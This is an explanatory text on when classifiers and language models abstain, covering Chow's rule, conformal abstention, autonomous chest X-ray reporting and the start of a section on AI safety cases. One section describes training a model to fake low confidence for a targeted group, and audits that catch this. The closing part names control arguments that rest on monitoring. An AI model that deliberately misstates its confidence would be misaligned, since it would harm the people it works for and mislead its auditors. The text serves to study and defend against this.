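C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out in 1957 and 1970 when such a machine should refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, passing the case to a person costs R, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the machine is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p)E on average. Chow's rule is to answer when this is less than R, which gives

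answer if p > 1 − R/E

If the harm from a wrong answer equals the cost of 50 reviews, the machine should answer only when p is above 98%. The verification competition's threshold of 93.75% follows from the same rule with R = 10 and E = 160.

The rule requires a true probability. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 98% of the cases to which it gives 98% confidence. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that, for a calibrated classifier, the probability of the top class is the best possible score for deciding when to abstain.

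The rule also needs costs, which can be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. Instead of stating costs, they set a target for the conditional error and answer as many cases as the target allows. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, describe another option, which is to fix the coverage and minimize the error.

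### The risk–coverage curve

The *risk–coverage curve* plots a classifier's conditional error against its coverage as the threshold falls and the classifier accepts more test cases, from most to least confident. At 100% coverage, the conditional error equals the classifier's ordinary error rate.

The curve depends only on how the score ranks the cases. A network that reports 99.9% confidence for cases it gets right 95% of the time has the same curve as a calibrated one that ranks the cases identically. Geifman and El-Yaniv could therefore use the network's highest class score without treating it as a probability. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, this score gave a conditional error of 10%. A more elaborate score, which measures how much the output varies when the network is run repeatedly with random parts switched off, gave more than 20%.

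The table shows the coverage they reached on test images at several targets. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Target for the conditional error | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 45% | 49% |
| 10% | 60% | 65% |
| 20% | 78% | 87% |

Better classifiers need to abstain less often. The ImageNet network in the table had to skip a third of the images to get its error down to 10%. BEiT, the larger model from the previous section, misclassifies only 11% of ImageNet images without skipping any.

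### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A curve drawn from a sample is only an estimate, so Geifman and El-Yaniv put an upper bound on the error at each threshold they try. If the classifier accepts n calibration cases and gets k of them wrong, the bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, the zero-failure bound from the first section.

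Take 1,000 calibration cases, a target of 5% and 95% confidence, so that δ is 0.05.

| Cases accepted | Errors | Observed error | Upper bound for one threshold | Upper bound corrected for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| 600 | 22 | 3.7% | 5.2% | 6.1% |

If the developer had fixed a single threshold in advance, one that accepted 400 cases would pass and one that accepted 600 would fail, even though only 3.7% of the 600 answers were wrong. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% would make 22 or fewer errors in 600 cases more than 7% of the time, which exceeds the 5% chance of a wrongful pass that we agreed to tolerate. It would make ten or fewer errors in 400 cases only about 1% of the time.

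The last column applies when the developer tries several thresholds on the same cases, which gives bad thresholds more chances to pass by luck. If ten thresholds were all slightly too lax and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 50%. Dividing δ by ten limits each threshold's chance to 0.5%, so the chance that at least one passes is at most 5%. After this correction, the threshold tested on 400 cases fails too, with a bound of 5.3%. With nine errors instead of ten, it would pass at 4.9%.

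Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure tries ten thresholds on 1,000 cases. It starts in the middle of the sorted list. If the bound is below the target, it lowers the threshold to accept more cases; otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step halves the range, so ten are enough for up to 1,024 cases. The procedure returns the last threshold and its bound. The guarantee applies to that bound, which can be above the target if the confidence scores rank the cases badly, so a user has to check it.

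Their proof is only a sketch. It treats each threshold as independent of the calibration cases, although the search uses results on those cases to choose it. A stricter developer can choose the threshold on one set of cases and compute the bound on a fresh set, as the smoothing certifier does with its noisy copies. The fresh set tests only one threshold, so the bound needs no correction.

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments, the error on test images never exceeded the bound. They had split each collection at random, which made the calibration and test images alike. The proof assumes that all cases are drawn independently from the same source, a slightly stronger assumption than the exchangeability that conformal calibration needs. Like the zero-failure bound, the guarantee covers only one fixed system, as Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*.

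### Software that signs off normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, identifies normal chest X-rays of standing adults. When its confidence is high enough, it issues a normal report without a radiologist's involvement. All other X-rays go to the radiologists' worklist. A normal report counts as a verdict of "safe", and an X-ray left for a radiologist counts as an abstention, even if the software marks suspected findings on it.

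ChestLink holds the first class IIb CE certificate for autonomous chest X-ray analysis, according to Sectra (2026), a Swedish company that agreed in March 2026 to buy ChestLink's maker, Oxipit. A CE certificate allows a product to be sold in the European Union, and IIb is the second-highest of four risk classes for medical devices. British hospitals may not use the software autonomously because UK radiation rules require a human operator to sign every report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has given a "breakthrough" designation to a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports but leaves final approval to a radiologist (AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*).

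Three studies ran ChestLink on old films and compared its readings with doctors' readings. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) used films from primary care in Oulu, Finland. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) used one film per patient from four hospitals in and around Copenhagen. A Birmingham group used outpatient and inpatient films, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

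| | Oulu | Copenhagen | Birmingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 9,579 | 1,529 | 82,761 |
| Share that were normal | 48% | 28% | 45% |
| Share of normal films cleared (certified recall) | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Share of all films cleared (coverage) | 18% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Abnormal films among those cleared | 9 of 1,701 | 10 of 130 | 426 of 9,821 |
| Conditional error | 0.5% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 95% upper bound on that error | 0.9% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
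| Serious findings missed | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Medical papers usually emphasise *sensitivity*, the share of abnormal films that the software does not clear. Sensitivity was above 99% in both Oulu and Copenhagen, but the conditional error was about 15 times higher in Copenhagen. The software there cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal films, and those ten made up one in 13 of all the films it cleared.

Part of the difference comes from the mix of patients, since 72% of the Copenhagen films were abnormal, compared with 52% in Oulu. But with Oulu's mix, the Copenhagen rates would still give a conditional error of 3.3%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study counted as normal. In Oulu, the original radiologist had reported findings on 156 of the cleared films, or 9%. Two radiologists reviewed these and dismissed 147 of the findings as insignificant, including healed rib fractures.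 The other nine were slightly enlarged hearts, slightly denser lungs and a small amount of fluid. The Copenhagen study counted even minor findings as abnormal. Its one critical miss was a faint sign of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

The Oulu study is also the least independent of the three, because one of its authors works for Oxipit and Oxipit's software sorted the written reports into normal and abnormal.

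Plesner and colleagues found that ordinary radiology reports missed 28% of the abnormal films in Copenhagen and 6.5% of the critical ones, while the ChestLink software missed 0.9% and 0.2%. This comparison overstates how well the software reads X-rays, because ChestLink left 91% of all films to the radiologists, and anyone who called that many films suspicious would miss very little.

### What the radiologists save

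Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. Of the three studies, only the one in Oulu falls within that range. The share of time saved is probably smaller than the share of films cleared, because normal films tend to be quick to read. The remaining work also becomes harder. In Oulu, clearing the easy films would have raised the abnormal share of the radiologists' worklist from 52% to 63%. Nash and colleagues warn that such a list could tire radiologists and lead to errors, and that trainees need to see normal films to learn what normal looks like.

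*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of various tools and reports that they cleared 42% of films on average. That figure is too high because, for the Copenhagen study, the review uses the share of normal films cleared, 28%, instead of the share of all films. The review also highlights a Russian study, with the same lead author, in which software cleared 55% of 575,549 films from preventive check-ups. According to the review, all the films left for radiologists were abnormal. That means 45% of all films were abnormal, although the review puts the usual rate in preventive imaging at 1% to 20%. The labels may have depended on the software's own sorting.

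In another study by Plesner's group, clearing more films meant missing more abnormal ones. The study tested a different commercial tool on 1,961 patients at three thresholds, as RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* and AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* report. This time, minor findings counted as normal. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

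| Abnormal films missed | Normal films cleared | Coverage | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% | 9% | under 1% |
| 1% | 47.1% | 18% | 3% |
| 2% | 52.7% | 21% | 6% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the lowest one clears about 53 more films, of which about 12 are abnormal. The average error of 6% therefore includes a group of films in which nearly one verdict in four is wrong. Chow's rule applies to each film individually and would send these films to a radiologist unless a miss were less than about four times as bad as a review. A target for average error allows them to be cleared because the many easy films keep the average low.

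At all three thresholds, the tool missed fewer critical findings than the radiologists' reports did. But its mistakes were more serious on average, probably because the software, unlike the radiologists, has no information about why the patient came in. Even when a normal report is correct, the patient may need further tests. Nash and colleagues mention a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows.

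### When the patients change

The guarantee fails if future cases differ from the calibration cases. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) tested one system on two collections of chest X-rays. When the system called an X-ray normal, it was wrong 2% of the time in a collection where 24% were abnormal and 15% of the time in one where 71% were. A guarantee based on the first collection would not have held for the second.

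A low conditional error can also mislead when abnormal films are rare. The review by Vasilev and colleagues includes an Indian study of about a million films in which the software cleared 99.8%, with a conditional error of 0.1%. By the review's reconstruction, the software missed a third of the abnormal films. Only 0.3% of the films were abnormal, so clearing every film without examining it would have given a conditional error of 0.3%.

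Oxipit begins each installation by analysing the hospital's past films, which helps with differences between hospitals but not with later changes. Nash and colleagues list new equipment, a different mix of patients and new reporting standards as causes of this drift. Radiologists would usually notice it, but they don't read the films that autonomous software clears. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of them.

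The sample of cleared cases that people re-check has to be large. If radiologists had re-read a tenth of the 1,701 films cleared in Oulu and found no mistakes, they could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 1.7%, a weaker bound than the original study's 0.9%.

### Overconfident scores

Chow's rule fails when a classifier is overconfident. If a classifier reports 99% confidence for cases it gets right 90% of the time, an operator with a threshold of 98% will accept them all. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure avoids this problem as long as the scores rank the cases well, because it counts actual errors instead of treating the scores as probabilities.

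Neither method works when a classifier is most confident where it is wrong. If mistakes are scattered among the highest scores, raising the threshold removes correct answers along with wrong ones, and the procedure may find no threshold that meets the target. Rabanser shows that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. For example, applying the same increasing function to every score leaves their order unchanged.

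Scores are especially unreliable for models that describe images in words. A caption has no fixed list of alternatives to spread the probability over, so systems often measure how well the text matches the image. Sarkar and colleagues found that this measure varies by subject, so a single threshold can be strict for one kind of image and lax for another. They improved the measure by averaging over similar examples from a stored collection and comparing each caption with plausible wrong ones.

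Confident mistakes are most dangerous on kinds of input that appeared in neither training nor calibration. Some systems therefore also abstain on inputs that look different from their training data, which Lenders and colleagues call novelty rejection. ChestLink's restriction to standing adults is a simple version of this.

### A good average can hide a badly served group

Suppose a classifier answers for 450 of 900 patients in a large group and makes 9 errors, and answers for 20 of 100 patients in a small group and makes 4. Overall, 13 of 470 answers are wrong, and the upper bound on the error rate is 4.4%, so the classifier meets a target of 5%. But in the small group 20% of the answers are wrong, compared with 2% in the large group, and only 20% of patients get a quick answer, compared with 50%.

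Abstention can widen such a gap between groups. Lenders and colleagues cite work by Jones and colleagues showing that a reject option can raise overall accuracy while harming some groups. The extra abstentions may mainly remove errors on the large group. Nash and colleagues report that some chest X-ray studies found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities.

Calibrating each group separately would expose the gap but requires enough cases in each. Even with no errors, a group needs 59 accepted cases to meet a 5% target with 95% confidence, and the small group above has only 20. Coverage also differs between groups of patients for ordinary medical reasons. In the Copenhagen study, ChestLink correctly cleared 11.6% of outpatients' films, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, compared with 7.8% of films overall.

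Lenders and colleagues propose a classifier that abstains when a prediction looks unfair as well as when it is uncertain. It checks whether a person belongs to a subgroup that it tends to treat badly, then compares the prediction with the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured group. A confident prediction that looks unfair goes to a reviewer with an explanation. If the prediction looks unfair and is also uncertain, the method reverses it. The method narrowed the differences between groups, but no person checks the reversed predictions.

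### Abstention as a pretext

An operator can also create abstentions on purpose. Rabanser shows how to train a model that reports low confidence for a chosen group of inputs while its overall accuracy stays high. A lender could use this against applicants from a neighbourhood it does not want to serve. The model would still predict correctly which of them would repay, but their applications would be sent for human review and might never be processed. The lender could then present the delay as caution about an uncertain prediction, when openly refusing the applicants might break the law.

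Rabanser's proposed audit checks calibration. An auditor runs the model on reference cases with known answers and compares its confidence with its accuracy. A model with artificial doubts might report 60% confidence for the targeted group but be right 95% of the time. The audit also uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The proof stops the operator from showing the auditor a different model or altering the scores, while keeping the model secret.

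An auditor can detect artificial doubt only if the reference cases include enough of the people affected, and the lender knows better than the auditor who they are. An operator can also disadvantage a group without altering the model's confidence, by neglecting the cases left for human review. To catch that, an auditor would have to compare how long people in each group wait for a human decision.

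## Conformal abstention: language models that decline to answer

Language models usually give an answer even when they don't know it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, point out that most benchmarks encourage this, because a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. Training a model to admit ignorance can make it refuse too often. An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and add a rule for when to withhold its answer. *Conformal abstention* takes this rule from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one.

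### From a set of answers to one answer or none

Suppose a model sorts security alerts by type of attack and gives each type a probability. The usual version of the technique, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case. A simple one is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
2. Take n calibration cases with known answers and record the score of the correct answer in each.
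3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the miss rate the user tolerates. With 200 cases and α = 5%, it is the 191st.
4. For a new case, return every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The probability that this score is at or below the cut-off, which puts the correct answer in the set, is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%, however poor the model is.

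The system acts on an alert only when its set holds exactly one answer, and otherwise sends the alert to a human analyst. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so an answer needs a probability of at least 30% to enter the set. An alert whose possible answers have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% gets a set of one, and the system acts. An alert with 50%, 40% and 10% gets a set of two and goes to the analyst. If an answer needed at least 60%, the second alert would get an empty set and still go to the analyst.

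The proof that this rule limits errors takes two steps:

P(the system acts and is wrong) ≤ P(the correct answer is outside the set) ≤ α

The first step holds because, if a system acts wrongly, its set contains only a wrong answer, so the correct answer is outside the set. The second step is the guarantee of conformal prediction.

### What a 5% limit permits

The proof limits the unconditional error, which equals coverage times the conditional error. A system that never acts therefore meets any limit. A system that acts on 6 alerts in 100 and gets 5 of them wrong meets a 5% limit, although it is wrong on 83% of the alerts it acts on.

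Li (2026) developed a theory of this problem in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* after apparently seeing it happen. LightGBM, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, met its error target in one run by acting on none of the alerts. Li then retrained it with 20 different random seeds, and every new version correctly sorted about 95% of the alerts. Li now attributes the first result to a one-off training fault. The bound's weakness follows from the arithmetic, so it remains even if that run was faulty.

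### Sorting security alerts

Li's main experiment used six language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Each model sorted alerts from three public datasets into categories from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Li calibrated each of the 18 model-dataset pairs on 200 alerts, with five random splits of the data and four error targets. The table gives percentages of all alerts, averaged over the 18 pairs.

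| Error target | Acted on wrongly | Acted on correctly | Pairs within target on all five splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 70.4% | 17 of 18 |
| 5% | 1.5% | 83.4% | 16 of 18 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 81.3% | 16 of 18 |
| 20% | 4.0% | 74.5% | 16 of 18 |

Of the 72 combinations, 65 (90.3%) stayed within the target on every split. The other seven exceeded it on at least one split, which the guarantee allows because it holds only on average.

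Much of the 83.4% at the 5% target comes from the 12 of 18 pairs in which the model's error rate was already within 5% when it answered everything. For those pairs, the conformal rule lowered the share of correct actions from 97% to 94%. The task was also easier than real triage because every alert was a known attack and each dataset had only two or three types. The full ATT&CK catalogue has more than 600 techniques.

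The average also obscures a model-dataset pair that is too unreliable to deploy. On RT-IoT2022, a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, Google's Gemma-2 9B acted on only 9.9% of alerts and got 36.3% of those wrong. It still passed the 5% test because its unconditional error, measured over all alerts, was 3.6%.

The table also shows that, above 5%, a looser target led to fewer correct actions. With a higher tolerated miss rate, an answer needs a higher probability to enter the set, and beyond some point, sets that held one answer become empty. In one split of CIC-IDS-2018, another of the datasets, Qwen-3 8B with a 20% target made no wrong decisions and left 22% of alerts to analysts. The correct answer was outside the set for exactly those alerts, so all the misses counted against the target were cases the system didn't act on. A plain confidence threshold, which Li chose by counting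 errors on the same calibration alerts, acted on every alert and got 96.7% of them right, while the conformal rule acted correctly on 78.0%. The plain threshold has no guarantee, but loosening a conformal target to automate more decisions may reduce the number automated.

### A minimum action rate

Li's remedy is to require a minimum action rate ρ as well as the error limit α. If the system acts on at least a share ρ of alerts and makes errors on at most a share α of them, then

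conditional error ≤ α/ρ

and it acts correctly on at least ρ − α of all alerts. With α = 5% and ρ = 80%, at most 6.25% of its actions are wrong and it handles at least 75% of alerts correctly. A system that always abstains now fails.

The action rate is easy to measure because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An operator fixes the cut-off, runs the system on m fresh alerts and counts how often it acts. Subtracting √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) from the observed rate gives a lower bound on the true rate with confidence 1 − δ. At 90% confidence, the amount subtracted is 3 percentage points for 1,288 alerts but 21 points for 26, the number Li had left in the smallest dataset. With a floor of 50%, 16 of the 18 pairs passed.

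The lower bound on the action rate applies to the cut-off in use, while the conformal error limit holds on average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. Li therefore doesn't combine them into a single confidence level.

When a system acts too rarely, the operator needs to know whether a different cut-off would help. A cut-off produces a single answer for an alert only if the probability it requires is above that of the second most likely type and no higher than that of the most likely type. Li defines the *capacity* as the largest share of alerts for which one cut-off can produce a single answer. Like the action rate, it can be estimated without knowing the correct answers. A model that always splits its probability evenly between its top two types has a capacity of zero. If the capacity is below ρ, the operator needs a different model.

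Even when capacity is high, the cut-off that automates the most alerts may allow too many errors, so the operator must use labelled alerts to find the highest action rate that any cut-off can reach within the error limit. If that rate is at least ρ, recalibration can help; otherwise, the operator has to accept more errors or find a better model. The table shows the three pairs with the lowest action rates, for a 5% error limit and one split of the data.

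| Model and dataset | Capacity | Highest action rate within the error limit | Actual action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, RT-IoT2022 | 80.3% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Mistral 7B, CIC-IDS-2018 | 100% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, CIC-IDS-2018 | 91.5% | 63.7% | 55.2% |

All three have ample capacity, but a new cut-off could barely improve the first two. For the third, Li searched the calibration alerts for a better cut-off and found one that allowed action on 60.5% of the test alerts, with an unconditional error of 3.6%. The improvement matters only to an operator whose floor is above 55%, since the original cut-off already met the 50% floor. The new cut-off also lacks the conformal guarantee, because Li chose it by counting calibration errors.

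### Limiting the error among the answers given

A minimum action rate limits the conditional error only indirectly, and several recent methods aim at it directly. Their starting point is *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal prediction to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. It chooses the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the calibration losses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

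The added 1 assumes the worst possible loss on the new case.

The unconditional error fits this scheme because raising the confidence threshold can remove wrong answers but never add them. The conditional error doesn't fit because it can rise when a higher threshold removes correct answers and leaves the wrong ones. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong and a higher threshold removes 10 correct ones, the conditional error rises from 5% to 5.6%.

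*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α to an abstention. The average loss is at most α exactly when at most a fraction α of the answers given are wrong. Raising the threshold for answering past a wrong answer lowers its loss from 1 to α, but raising it past a correct answer increases its loss from 0 to α. The average loss can therefore cross α several times as the threshold rises, and one extra calibration case may change the chosen threshold a lot.

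Angelopoulos proves that the error exceeds the target α by at most β, which measures this instability as the change in loss when one case joins or leaves the calibration set. The user can compensate by aiming for α − β. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, β was about 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and just above 90% with it. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data, but has not yet proved that this estimate is reliable. A system that always abstains has an average loss of exactly α, so it also meets the target.

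Two other methods build in a minimum acceptance rate. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, first select the cases with the highest confidence and then apply conformal risk control to those. The selection can break exchangeability, because the calibration cases help set the selection threshold and the new case doesn't. One version of their method restores exchangeability by recomputing the threshold with each new case included. A second, faster version computes the threshold once and adds a safety margin.

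Both versions met their targets for acceptance and error, but accepted cases often received more than one answer. On CIFAR-10, with 70% of images accepted and a 10% error limit, the faster version returned an average of about 2.45 of the ten labels per accepted image. On eye scans graded for diabetic damage, it returned an average of about 2.6 of the five grades per accepted scan. A doctor who needs one grade would have to treat many of these scans as abstentions.

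Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, jointly certify the conditional error, the acceptance rate and the net benefit after subtracting a penalty for abstentions. If no threshold satisfies the requirements, their program returns "infeasible", so the certifier itself abstains on the whole system. When the task was to label every pixel in a collection of photographs, they certified an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than a cruder bound allowed, but the cruder bound did better on a second collection.

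### Answers in free text

Conformal sets work when the possible answers form a short list. A question in ordinary language has too many correctly worded answers to score them all, so Xu, Chen and colleagues score only the answer the model produced. A simple score is *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely the words of the answer are, on average, under the probabilities the model assigns.

Their method starts with a chosen share of questions to answer. It sets a cut-off from the sorted uncertainty scores of n calibration questions, as in split conformal prediction, but the guarantee covers how often the system answers instead of how often it is correct. To answer 40% of questions, the system takes the score 40% of the way up the list and answers only questions that score below it. A new question does so with a probability between 40% and 40% + 1/(n + 1).

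The bound on correctness follows from Bayes' rule:

P(correct, given an answer) = P(answer, given correct) × P(correct) / P(answer)

Suppose the model answers 500 of 1,000 calibration questions correctly, and 320 of those 500 answers fall below the cut-off for 40% participation. The bound is then about 0.64 × 0.5/0.4, or 80%, which is the accuracy on the 400 calibration questions the system would answer, with a small correction. The user chooses how often the system answers and learns how accurate it is, but can't set the accuracy in advance.

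The proof has a gap, because it assumes the model's accuracy on the calibration questions is its true accuracy. A model that gets 50 of 100 calibration questions right might have a true accuracy of 42%. Choosing the threshold with a binomial bound, as in selective classification, would account for this sampling error.

Xu, Chen and colleagues also developed a better uncertainty score. It measures how strongly the parts of the network thought to store facts change the model's internal representation as it answers, on the theory that the changes are larger when the model has relevant knowledge. They tested it on six sets of questions, covering general knowledge, science, common sense and school mathematics, and report an average conditional correctness of 75.0%. They built the score from labelled examples, using 80% of the questions for this, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

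### Comparing methods at equal answer rates

Xu, Chen and colleagues don't report an answer rate with the 75.0%, so the figure alone is weak evidence of how useful the system is. Almost any method can raise its conditional correctness by answering fewer questions. If one method answers 20% of questions with 90% accuracy and another answers 80% with 85% accuracy, the second may be better, because it might reach 95% on the 20% of questions where it is most confident.

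For this reason, Xu, Chen and colleagues compared uncertainty scores at the same answer rates, from 10% to 90%, and theirs generally gave the highest correctness. They also measured how likely each score was to rank a random correct answer as more certain than a random wrong one, where 50% is chance. With Gemma-3 4B, their score reached between 71% and 86%. It beat the best rival by 16 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but by only 1 point on common-sense questions. On the mathematics problems, perplexity reached 53%, so abstaining on high-perplexity answers would have removed correct and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

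### An average over calibration sets

The conformal guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 200 calibration cases and a 5% limit, about 45% of calibration sets give a cut-off with a true miss rate above 5%. For one set in 20, the miss rate is nearly 8%. The operator has only one calibration set and can't tell from the guarantee whether its miss rate is above the limit.

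The guarantee also needs exchangeability, which security data rarely satisfy because attackers change their methods. Li tested this by calibrating on one dataset and applying the cut-off to another. In all eight tests the unconditional error stayed below 5%, but the action rate sometimes fell sharply. Qwen-3 8B, calibrated on HIKARI-2021, the third dataset, and tested on CIC-IDS-2018, acted on only 4.3% of alerts. In these tests the change in data led to abstentions instead of errors, but no theorem guarantees this.

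### Who decides what is correct

A guarantee on errors covers only answers that are wrong under the calibration labels. Li shows that coarser labels can hide mistakes, as abstention does. If a system confuses two kinds of denial-of-service attack, which flood a server with traffic, its answer is wrong when the label specifies the kind but right when the label is just "denial of service". Each of a classifier's errors on the fine labels must therefore end up as a wrong action, an abstention or a mistake hidden by the coarse labels. In Li's test with a conventional classifier and a 5% limit, the coarse labels hid a mistake on only one of 47,425 alerts, but similar categories might be confused more often in a catalogue of 600.

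Another AI model often grades free-text answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues first used a program to compare each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 then reviewed the answers that the program rejected, and together they could overturn a rejection. Nothing rechecked the answers that the program accepted, so the second check could only raise the measured correctness, although the program had surely been wrong to reject some of the answers that the models restored.

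Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, compared their AI judge with human markers on about 4,300 answers, and the two agreed on 91.69%. The 8.3% disagreement rate is large relative to an error target of 10%. If the judge marks 10% of a system's answers as wrong and disagrees with people on 8.3%, people might mark anywhere from about 2% to 18% as wrong.

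### Separate thresholds for groups

A system with a low average error can also perform badly on a particular group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They aimed for a conditional error of at most 10%, with 95% confidence. With a single threshold for all questions, the error exceeded this limit in 9% to 11% of 500 trials, even when the mix of questions stayed the same. When the share of hard questions changed, the error exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

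Their method sorts the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, gives each group its own threshold, and divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among the groups. If a group's threshold rejects a question, the method tests the question again against a threshold shared by all groups, which it calibrates only on questions rejected in this way. The table compares the two approaches when the mix of questions is unchanged.

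| Model | Single threshold: answered | Error | Trials over limit | Group thresholds: answered | Error | Trials over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

With the group thresholds, the models met the limit mainly by answering far fewer questions. Since the answer rates differ so much, the table doesn't show that grouping works better than a stricter single threshold would. The groups also aren't independent of the threshold, because Salem and colleagues defined "hard" questions as those on which the model was least certain. When they repeated the test with a changed mix of easy and hard questions, this time using a separate model to judge difficulty, the single threshold still failed. On a harder benchmark with ten options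 per question, some models abstained on every question.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Lee, Jung and Park do not assume exchangeability. Their system adjusts its threshold as it runs, using only users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback on its answers. For each question it draws one of 1,000 thresholds at random, favouring those that have done well so far. When it answers, it uses the feedback to score every threshold that would have allowed the answer, not only the one it drew, which speeds up learning. When it abstains, it doesn't find out whether the answer it withheld was right.

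The guarantee covers the conditional error over the whole stream of questions, even if an opponent chooses them. The permitted excess over the target shrinks only as 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. For 60,000 questions, a 10% target and 95% confidence, the theorem allows a conditional error of about 15% if the system answers everything and about 20% if it answers half. The guarantee weakens further as the system answers less, until there is almost none for a system that answers very rarely.

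The experiments show a similar excess. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to answer a mix of questions from an easier and a harder dataset, with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder dataset and 13.8% when four-fifths did. On the harder questions alone, it was between 16% and 21% whatever the mix, so this method doesn't keep the error rate within the target for each group either.

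They also tested the system against an AI agent that saw its past decisions and chose questions to make it fail. At first the agent asked only hard questions, and the system abstained more often. The agent then mixed easy questions on which the model was unsure, to lower the threshold again, with hard ones on which the model was overconfident. Across 15,000 questions the system kept its error below the 20% target, but the agent could still make it abstain.

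## Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm: the cyber safety case template

The statistical methods in the last two sections need cases with known answers. A developer who wants to know whether a language model could help someone attack a power station has no such cases and can't safely create them. Developers instead test the model on harmless tasks that need similar skills and argue from the results. A safety case sets out this argument step by step so that other people can check it.

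Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four types of argument:

| Type | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards |
| Control | The system could not cause one with the existing safeguards, such as monitoring |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended |
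| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe |

They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. An inability argument is the simplest because it needs no claims about safeguards. It works well for a weak model such as GPT-2, but Clymer and colleagues rate its "scalability" as weak because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities.

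### From the top claim to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause harm through cyberattacks. The template describes what the developer would have to establish and contains no results for a real model. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Some steps divide a claim into parts, which works only if the list of parts is complete. Others replace a claim about the world with a claim about something measurable, which works only if the two are closely related.

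One branch of the template runs as follows:

1. **Top claim.** Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
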